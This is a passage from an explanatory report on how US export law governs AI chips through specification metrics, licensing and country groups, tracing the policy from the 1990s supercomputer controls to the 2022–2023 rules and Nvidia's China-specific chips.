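# Governing AI chips by their specifications and uses

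## What chip specifications measure and how export law uses them

An AI chip is a processor built or used for the large parallel calculations of artificial intelligence. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens, or accelerators that work similarly. A company needs thousands of them to build a leading AI model. The United States, whose firms own the leading designs, restricts who may buy them. Its export rules depend partly on measurements of the chip (how fast it calculates, reads memory and exchanges data with other chips) and partly on who wants the chip and why.

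The stated reasons for American export controls on AI chips are mostly military. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), chips have been a focus of American export policy for several years, partly because AI chips may be valuable to adversaries and their armed forces. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge of the controls. In explaining them, BIS (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the example of using AI to model nuclear explosions, which takes a great deal of data and computation.

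A chip's hardware does not determine what it is used for. A hospital could train a system to read scans on the same processor that a weapons laboratory uses, or a company building a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability), and the best gaming cards do much of the same arithmetic. A ban on all fast chips would therefore disrupt a lot of ordinary business. BIS wrote that it did not want to "unduly interfere with commercial trade", and one member of Congress forwarded the agency a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by an overly broad rule. So regulators look for ways to distinguish between chips, buyers and purposes.

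In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, while a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold and an official can count. Large clusters of chips also draw enough power to be noticeable, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps of production. They concede that some specialized systems, including military ones, could be dangerous even though they need little computing power, so controls on large quantities of chips do not cover them.

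### Training, inference and the three bottlenecks

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, often many billions of them. To run the network, a chip repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. Engineers call the basic step a multiply-accumulate and write it D = A × B + C. Most of these steps do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do thousands at once. This is why GPUs suited AI well. Sastry and colleagues trace the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs in training.

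Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. The network processes examples, and a program measures its errors and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce them, repeating this many times. The amount of computation grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of passes through the data. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answers, without changing its weights. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a company may run many copies of a model for millions of people, so the total can be large. Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, the model has to generate many attempts, which is inference.

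SIA (2025), the trade association of the American semiconductor industry, describes AI hardware as computing, memory and networking. Any of the three can be the bottleneck, depending on the workload.

When a chip runs a language model for a single user, its memory speed can matter far more than its arithmetic speed. A model with 50 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 100 gigabytes. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and in a simple design the chip must read every weight for every token. Introl, a company that sells data-center services, reports in its article *BIS Reverses Course* that the Nvidia H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second. At those rates, reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes about a tenth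 of a millisecond. The chip would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for memory, and doubling its arithmetic speed would gain almost nothing.

Operators get around this by serving many users together. One reading of the weights can then serve about 200 requests before arithmetic becomes the limit. But the chip must also read a separate working record for each conversation, and these records grow with the length of the text, so memory often remains the constraint in inference. Arithmetic speed matters much more in training, where the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that faster memory still helps developers train larger models and keep their chips busy.

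Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data, matters most when many chips share one job. In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on part of the data or model and must regularly combine their results. If each chip had to send 100 gigabytes of corrections to the model after a step, the transfer would take a quarter of a second over a link of 400 gigabytes per second and a full second over a link of 100 gigabytes per second. Engineers can hide some of that delay by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, but if the transfer takes too long, the chips sit idle. Inference usually needs far fewer chips for each copy of the model, so slow links matter less.

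BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines both bandwidths for American law. "Total DRAM bandwidth" is the total traffic, in gigabytes per second, between the chip and its main working memory (DRAM, dynamic random access memory). It includes both the stacks of fast memory in the processor's package and ordinary memory chips outside it. "Interconnect bandwidth" is the total traffic in both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs, except traffic to other chips in the same package. Any memory traffic that a company leaves out of the second figure must be counted in the first, so a designer cannot keep it out of both by relabeling a connection.

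### Total processing performance and performance density

For arithmetic speed the law uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. The 2 follows an industry habit of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The bit length is that of the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip contains several processing units, their scores add up.

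The Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that has become a common yardstick, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so there is no need to double it again:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying by bit length makes speeds measured at different bit lengths comparable. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values and a 16-bit number 65,536, but AI tolerates coarse numbers well, and they need smaller circuits and less movement of data. Designers can typically double a chip's operations per second each time they halve the bit length. A plain count of operations would therefore make the same H100 look twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and whether it exceeded a legal limit could depend on which datasheet figure an official used. At 16 bits the chip performs half as many operations, about 989.5 trillion per second, and 989.5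 × 16 is again 15,832. In BIS's own example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

Some chips depart from this pattern because they are unusually fast at one bit length, and for those BIS uses the highest score. BIS also counts only "dense" calculations toward TPP. Some chips can skip zeros in suitably arranged data, which lets a manufacturer advertise a higher speed, but the skipped work does not count.

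TPP measures theoretical peak performance, which real programs only partly reach, and it leaves out memory and interconnect. Introl gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's. But the H200 is newer, and its larger and faster memory makes it clearly better for the inference job described above.

Analysts also use TPP to add up the computing power of different kinds of chips. They express the total in H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100, or about 15,800 TPP. Introl puts AMD's MI325X at 20,800 TPP, or about 1.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion is convenient, but it ignores everything TPP doesn't measure.

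The second legal measure, performance density, relates speed to size:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so the chip's performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.45. The area calculation includes only logic dies, which do the calculating, and only those whose transistors have the raised, non-planar shape that factories adopted for their finer processes. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, these are typically processes of 16 nanometers or below. A BIS official told a briefing in November 2023 that the whole area of such a die counts, including its small built-in memories, but that separate memory stacks do not.

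Regulators measure density as well as speed because a buyer who cannot get one fast chip may buy several slower ones. Lowering the limit on TPP to prevent this would also catch old data-center chips and consumer gaming chips that nobody meant to restrict. Density helps to distinguish those chips from the ones regulators want to control. Suppose two chips both have a TPP of 2,000, but one uses 800 square millimeters of silicon and the other uses 200. Their densities are 2.5 and 10. The second chip almost certainly has a better design or comes from a newer factory, and four of them would deliver 8,000 TPP from the same 800 square millimeters. CSET adds that denser chips usually use less energy for the same work, which lowers the cost of training large models.

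Density is still only a proxy. A designer could in principle lower it by spreading the same circuits over a larger die, though each chip would then use more silicon. Splitting a processor into small pieces and mounting them together does not avoid the rules because, according to CSET, a company must calculate both measures at the highest level of integration, up to and including the circuit board.

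### How an American export license works

BIS regulates "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations. Its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Each entry on the regulations' control list has a code. AI chips come under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Computers that contain such chips come under 4A090. Other entries, with a D or an E in the code, cover the software and technical knowledge needed to develop or make the chips, so a company may need a license to send a design file abroad as well as the chips themselves.

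An item on the list can still be exported. The exporter first classifies the item, then checks whether the destination, buyer or intended use triggers a license requirement. If one does, the shipment may still qualify for a license exception, a standing permission to export without an individual license if set conditions are met. If no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS for a license.

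The outcome then depends a good deal on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve. A presumption of approval reverses this default, and case-by-case review has no default. The policy also affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

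Export restrictions depend partly on the destination's country group. Countries in Group A face the fewest restrictions, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists countries of concern in Group D under numbered headings, such as D:1 for national security and D:4 for missile technology. A country can appear under several headings. The most important heading for AI chips is D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not in D:5, so chip rules usually name it separately.

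The State Department's list of arms embargoes determines which countries belong to D:5, even where BIS's own table differs. For example, the State Department removed Cambodia from the embargo list on November 7, 2025, citing its pursuit of peace and its cooperation on defense and transnational crime. The D:5 restrictions lapsed with the embargo, although BIS's table still marked Cambodia as a member until February 2026, when BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) deleted the mark. The State Department's decision changed the terms on which Cambodia could buy AI chips, although the stated reasons did not involve computing. Cambodia remains in D:1 and subject to that group's restrictions.

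The buyer's nationality can matter as much as the destination. In CSET's examples, based on the rules as of October 2023, an application to send H100 chips to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba would probably fail, while one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud would probably succeed.

Factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make most advanced chips, so export controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. US law reaches foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out several versions of it for different goods and targets. The version for AI chips, in the text dated November 2024, has two parts. The first part requires that the chip be of a listed type and either be the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software, or come from a plant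 where an essential piece of equipment, which can be testing equipment, is itself the product of such American technology or software. The second part requires that the chip be going to a country in certain groups, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

A chip designed in Europe and manufactured in Taiwan for a customer in China can fall under American law without entering the United States, if an essential machine in the factory is the product of American technology. This first condition is easy to meet in practice, because a few suppliers dominate several steps of the supply chain. Once the rule covers a chip, the exporter answers the same questions about classification, destination, use and user as for an American-made chip, and may not need a license.

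### The five things a rule can fix

Every rule on AI chips fixes at least one of five things, and most combine several.

| What the rule fixes | Typical form | What officials need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A limit on TPP, performance density or bandwidth | The datasheet, or the result of a laboratory test |
| Market | Stricter terms for some countries, or for data-center chips than for consumer chips | Where the shipment is going, and how the maker designed and advertised the chip |
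| Use | A ban on work on weapons or military intelligence | What the buyer runs on the chip after delivery |
| User | A ban on named organizations, or on firms with headquarters in certain countries | Who owns the buyer, and who else will have access |
| Quantity | A cap on the number of chips or on their total TPP | The sum of all shipments, across sellers if the cap covers more than one |

A limit on specifications is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can check a chip against it before sale and the result does not change afterward. The same limit applies whatever the chip is for, whether the buyer is a hospital or an army. Because the limit is fixed, manufacturers can design a chip that scores just under it and performs well on whatever it does not measure, as Nvidia did in response to the first controls on AI chips.

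Rules about users and uses target the harm that worries governments more directly, but they depend on what sellers know. Many apply only when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden destination, user or use. CSET notes that the term is defined broadly enough to include awareness that a future violation is likely, and that a firm is treated as knowing whatever any one of its employees knows. Sellers therefore have reason to question buyers, though a determined buyer can set up a shell company and give false answers.

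The number of chips matters because their computing power adds up. A university with fifty H100s can do useful research, while an organization with fifty thousand can train a very large model, even though each chip has the same TPP. A cap on quantity can limit either the number of chips or their total TPP. Limiting the number gives buyers a reason to choose the fastest chips allowed. Limiting total TPP removes that incentive, but buyers still gain by choosing chips with better memory.

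Use is the hardest of the five to verify. A chip that trains a medical model this month can run weapons simulations the next, and its owner can rent it over the internet to someone in another country without moving it. An exporter's promise on a license application doesn't guard against either unless somebody checks afterward, which is one reason some researchers want to build limits into the hardware.

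## The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States controlled computer exports by speed long before AI chips existed. From August 1991 to April 2006, officials decided which computers needed an export license mainly by a single speed figure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The controls covered "high-performance computers", which included purpose-built supercomputers and, at times, fast workstations. Weapons laboratories used these machines to simulate nuclear explosions, while weather forecasters and banks bought them for civilian work.

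### How exporters calculated the figure

The instructions are in *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the American control list, in its 2001 version. An exporter first worked out the rate R, in millions of results per second, for each computing element, typically an arithmetic unit. The next step adjusted that rate for word length (WL), the number of bits in the numbers the element handled:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

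The factor is 1 at 64 bits, two-thirds at 32 bits and one-half at 16 bits. CTP was therefore kinder to short numbers than today's TPP, which halves the credit for an operation whenever the bit length halves. Finally, the exporter added up the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The fastest element counted in full, and others that shared its memory counted at 75 percent. Where elements had separate memories and exchanged data over channels, the percentage fell as the number of elements grew, to 30 percent for each element beyond the 256th. Slow channels could lower it further.

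Intel's 750-megahertz Pentium III Xeon, a server chip due in 2000, had an adder and a multiplier that counted as separate elements. If each delivers two 32-bit results per clock cycle, each scores 750 × 2 × 2/3 = 1,000 MTOPS, and the chip scores 1,000 + 750 = 1,750. Eight chips sharing memory have 16 elements and score 1,000 + 15 × 750 = 12,250. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists manufacturers' estimates of 1,750 for one chip and 12,251 for eight.

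The instructions made an exception for computers joined by a local network, whose performance exporters did not add together. This exception turned out to matter more than any of the coefficients. Fifty machines with one such chip each, wired together in an office, still counted as fifty separate machines of 1,750 MTOPS.

### Four tiers and two kinds of buyer

In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), as BIS was then called, raised the legal threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. President Clinton announced a broader reform in October 1995, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put it into effect in January 1996. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and judged that machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic applications.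 They sorted countries into four tiers, and the United States used country tiers again for AI chips in 2025.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a license (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS; officials generally approved |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Saudi Arabia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and uses, and for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work; above 7,000 for everyone else |
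| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | For almost any computer (from 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria); officials generally refused |

The rules for tier 3 depended on both a computer's specifications and its use. A seller could ship a 5,000-MTOPS workstation to a civilian company in India without a license, but needed one to ship the same workstation to an Indian missile laboratory. Officials reviewed applications for such military-related sales case by case. Above 7,000 MTOPS, the seller needed a license for the civilian company too, but could generally expect to get one. Buyers who received machines above 2,000 MTOPS without a license had to keep nationals of tier 4 countries from using them, in person or over a network.

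The split left the exporter to decide whether a buyer was civilian. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that, according to some industry and government officials, companies lacked the information to do this in some countries, particularly China. Commerce approved 395 licenses in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in fiscal year 1997. By September 1997, exporters had shipped 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses. Seventeen machines went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 the Justice Department announced that an IBM subsidiary had pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export law, with a fine of $8.5 million.

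In November 1997, Congress reduced exporters' discretion by requiring them to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license. The law also required Commerce to check on every such computer after delivery.

### What buyers promised and what inspectors saw

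When a sale did need a license, the government could attach safeguards. The 1996 rule lists 36 possible conditions, which together could give considerable control over how a buyer used a computer. Security staff at the site might have to inspect programs before they ran, stop a job in progress to examine its output, and read the usage logs every day. The buyer might have to keep the machine off outside networks, accept a monthly limit on processor time and pay for an independent audit every quarter. A university might have to set up a committee of its own experts to review each request to use the machine. The exporter might have to do all the maintenance, control the spare parts and keep a remote connection for inspecting work in progress. Firms that used a computer only for work such as banking, insurance or reservations usually faced fewer conditions.

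Enforcement fell well short of the listed safeguards. Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the safeguards ultimately the exporter's responsibility. Checks after delivery confirmed that the computer was in the right place, which is useful against physical diversion, but did not show how it was being used. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories said that an owner could easily conceal a computer's use and that the inspectors had no computer-specific training. Determining the use would have required experts and access to the machine's internal data. China allowed no checks until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

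### The limits chase the market

The January 2001 increase was the sixth revision of the controls, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). President Clinton had made all six since 1993, and his successor made another a year later.

| Announced | Limit in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware around that time |
|---|---|---|
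| October 1995 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | Computers of 4,000 to 5,000, by one estimate |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | Single chips at 2,130 and 2,469; an eight-chip machine at 8,983 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian; a lower military limit remained | An eight-chip machine at 12,251, expected by July |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-chip machines at 26,000, expected in early 2001 |
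| January 2001 | 85,000 for all buyers | Networks of ordinary computers at about 70,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 for all buyers | 32-chip machines, expected in early 2002 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years for civilian buyers in China and 95-fold for military buyers there. The distinction between civilian and military buyers ended in August 2000. Tier 2 was eliminated in January 2001, when its members joined tier 1 and could buy computers of any speed.

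The two single chips in the 1999 row, AMD's Athlon and Motorola's G4, were ordinary desktop processors. Until the limits rose in January 2000, sellers had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a desktop computer with either chip to a civilian in India. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), reports that by 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Some exceeded the level that officials had associated with strategic applications in 1996.

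In a July 1999 report to Congress, the president conceded that no limit could separate harmless computers from militarily useful ones, because weapons designers used computers at every performance level. GAO noted that the new limits rested on a judgment that slower machines were too widely available to control. Officials set the August 2000 limit slightly above the performance of an eight-chip machine they expected on the market within months. By 2002, they were setting the limit mostly by forecasting what manufacturers would soon sell. IT World Canada reported that the increase that year was based mainly on upcoming systems with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis than the administration had given.

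### Clusters

Raising the limits could not fix the exception for networked machines. By 1999 engineers were building "clusters", groups of ordinary computers that split a problem into parts and work on them simultaneously. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported clusters with a combined performance of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the tier 3 limit. All their parts were readily available, and a research center in India, a tier 3 country, had built its own cluster. GAO concluded that the control system was "ineffective" because it applied to machines individually.

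The comparison with 70,000 somewhat overstates the clusters' performance because, as GAO warned, adding up MTOPS ratings ignores the time a cluster spends distributing tasks and exchanging results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated that commodity clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. But linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Running a cluster took a lot of skilled labor, but Livermore thought this would be much less of a problem in India and China. Some problems cannot be divided into parts, and a control on single fast machines could still work for those.

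MTOPS was also a flawed metric. Government and industry experts told GAO that it depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and left out memory access times, connections between processors and the speed of internal data paths. A group of specialists had already found in 1997 that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. A Commerce advisory committee considered counting processors, measuring power or using a standard test program, but none of these would have dealt with clusters. Others suggested tagging exported computers and monitoring them remotely. Laboratory officials objected that a buyer could tamper with the tag, and that even a working tag would not show which application was running.

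Commerce and Defense largely accepted GAO's findings on clusters and on the metric. They rejected its call for an expert panel on alternatives, saying they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no evidence of a study as broad as the one it wanted.

### Whether the controls were worth having

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), a Stanford study for the US Departments of Commerce and Defense, sets out three premises on which supercomputer export controls rest: some important military problems require fast computers, some countries of concern are able to pursue those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible.

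Defenders of the controls had good evidence that fast computers had military value. An Energy Department study of June 1998 found that they could help China's nuclear program more than any other country's, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because simulations need test data. Foreign supply was also limited. GAO found that American manufacturers' only global competitors were three Japanese companies, and that Japan had similar controls. The fastest Russian, Chinese and Indian machines had confirmed or estimated speeds of around 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, and observers put Russia three to ten years behind the West. Refusing a license could therefore delay a weapons program by some years, at least until clusters matured.

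The controls also let the government see who the buyers were, which was one of the stated aims in 1996. From November 1997 to August 1999, the United States approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to tier 3 countries, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 required a license. For the rest, the notification system let four departments review the buyer before the machine shipped. This information was incomplete because some companies recorded a reseller as the final user.

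Industry groups answered that foreign competitors would fill any gap and that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology. Commerce added that many military tasks ran well enough on computers whose export nobody could control, and that computers were not a "choke point" for weapons production. Commerce relied heavily on a Stanford study, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), which had concluded that exports of computers below certain speeds could not be controlled. GAO found no empirical evidence in the study for that conclusion.

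The warning about foreign rivals was weak in the 1990s because there were few of them. The argument from commodity parts was much stronger, because American companies were selling the processors by the million, generally without government controls. Congress still kept the checks, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements.

### Adjusted peak performance

BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP) in April 2006. The United States and Japan had proposed the new measure, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, had adopted it in December 2005. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that CTP had come to overstate the performance of machines built from commodity processors compared with vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a long row of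 numbers. Calculating CTP could also require a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the result.

The new formula is simpler:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, because vector machines came closer to their theoretical peak in practice. The result is in "weighted teraflops".

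BIS's examples show how the measure treats clusters. A 2.6-gigahertz AMD Opteron processor performs two operations per cycle, so it scores 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 × 0.3 = 0.00156. A server with four of them scores 0.00624, and so does a cluster of any number of those servers joined by Ethernet, the standard office network. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 of the same processors scores about 6.39, because Cray's specially designed network makes them count as one machine. BIS had in effect stopped trying to control commodity clusters and kept its controls for machines that only a few specialized manufacturers could build.

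A processor that could not handle 64-bit numbers scored zero, however fast it was. The 8-bit and 16-bit operations that AI chips now rely on would have added nothing to a computer's rating.

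## The 2022 and 2023 rules: separating data-center chips from gaming chips

In October 2022 the United States began to control chips for the short-number arithmetic that adjusted peak performance (APP) ignored. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created entry 3A090 for AI chips and required a license to send them to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. APP remained in force for computers. The new entry applied to single chips, and a chip needed a license only if it met both of these conditions:

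- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and every connection except those to working memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The second figure is the predecessor of TPP and gives almost the same result. For both conditions, exporters had to use the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

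The limits closely matched the specifications of one product, Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020. By Nvidia's published figures, it scored 4,992 and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, the rule left out fast chips with slow links, including gaming cards, which are hard to combine into large clusters. For the same reason, a designer could avoid the rule by lowering either figure below its limit.

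### The A800 and H800

Nvidia lowered the link speed to comply with the rule. About a month after BIS announced it, Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that Chinese server makers were already advertising a chip called the A800. A distributor's specifications listed its links at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to run faster links, and Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Lee that the slower links were a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together.

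Nvidia then did the same with its next flagship, the H100, modifying it for export to China as the H800. According to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800. It kept the H100's TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit on speed.

The best public account of the slower links' effects comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Nvidia cut the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI.

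DeepSeek's engineers designed the model and the training software around the slow links. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to a few of its 256 specialized subnetworks, or "experts". The experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. The engineers took several steps to keep this manageable:

- They gave each server eight fast network cards, one per chip, to make up for some of the lost bandwidth.
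- During training they avoided splitting the arithmetic of a single layer across chips, a common technique that needs very fast links.
- They scheduled the work so that chips calculated and communicated at the same time.
- They limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token then crossed the network between servers no more than four times, and the faster links inside each server carried it the rest of the way.

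With these measures, up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks handled communication during training instead of calculating for the model, though an H100 would have needed some of that capacity for communication too. Zhao and colleagues do not estimate how much faster the same run would have been on H100s. DeepSeek still trained a leading model on the H800s. The number of chips may have constrained the company more than the links between them did. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand.

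BIS had given up on the interconnect condition well before DeepSeek released V3. In its revision of October 2023, BIS explained that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new test left out link speed altogether. (One of the agency's replies to commenters, in the same document, still says that it is keeping the criterion, but the new control text does not use it.)

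Link speed still matters, and for running models as well as training them. Zhao and colleagues work through an idealized case in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts and consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ≈ 6 million bytes

At 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of one of DeepSeek's network cards, this exchange takes about 121 microseconds. With two exchanges in each of the model's 61 layers, a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200. Nobody has tested the 1,200 figure, but the calculation shows how much a chip's value can depend on communication speed, which the 2023 test does not measure.

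### The October 2023 test

An exporter now calculates a chip's TPP and performance density, then decides whether its maker "designed or marketed" it for data centers. Together, these determine which of three categories the chip falls into.

| Type of chip | Full license | Notification exception | Outside 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed or marketed for data centers | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP from 1,600 to below 4,800 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Anything lower |
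| Any other chip | Never | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP below 4,800 |

The density limits force designers to use more silicon. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs more than about 810 square millimeters of logic to avoid a full license (4,800 ÷ 5.92). To avoid the notification as well, it would need more than 3,000 (4,800 ÷ 1.6), several times the largest die that a factory can print in one piece. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs only 750 square millimeters to avoid both, because its density only has to stay below 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, met these limits.

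The density limits make it more expensive, but not impossible, to replace one restricted chip with several slower ones. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is not controlled at any density, and ten chips at 1,590 together have the TPP of an H100. The buyer would need more servers, more power and many more connections.

The notification exception, which BIS named Notified Advanced Computing, works much like a fast license. Before the first shipment to China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, the seller notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days while several agencies review the sale. BIS can then refuse the exception and require a license. The exception does not cover military buyers or uses. When the rule came out, CSET noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard officials would apply.

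BIS also extended the license requirement to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to stop chips from reaching China through them. Outside the embargoed group, gaming chips and the lesser data-center chips needed no notification. CSET gave the example of a Vietnamese subsidiary of Baidu, which could buy Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, without any notice. Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) closed that route with corrections that required notification for any company headquartered in an embargoed country, even if the company itself was elsewhere.

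### Four chips

The table shows the results of both tests for four Nvidia chips, based on the company's published figures. The V100 is a data-center chip from 2017. The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, the month of the first rule.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 = 2,000 | 2,000 ÷ 815 = 2.45 | 300 | No license | Outside 3A090 |
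| A100 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | 600 | License | Full license |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.45 | 900 | License | Full license |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 = 5,285 | 5,285 ÷ 609 = 8.68 | 64 | No license | Notification |

Chips like the V100 are exempt because of the density measure. The V100's TPP is above 1,600, so a limit on TPP alone at that level would have covered it. If Nvidia had fit the same speed into less than 625 square millimeters, the chip's density would have been over 3.2 and an exporter would have had to notify BIS.

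The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP and performance density than the A100, but it is much worse for training large models because it has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the A100's 40 or 80, and about a tenth of the link speed. Its slow links kept it outside the 2022 rule's controls. Once BIS dropped the link-speed criterion, the numerical thresholds no longer separated the best gaming cards from data-center chips, so the rule had to distinguish them by whether they were "designed or marketed" for data centers.

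### Evidence of what a chip is for

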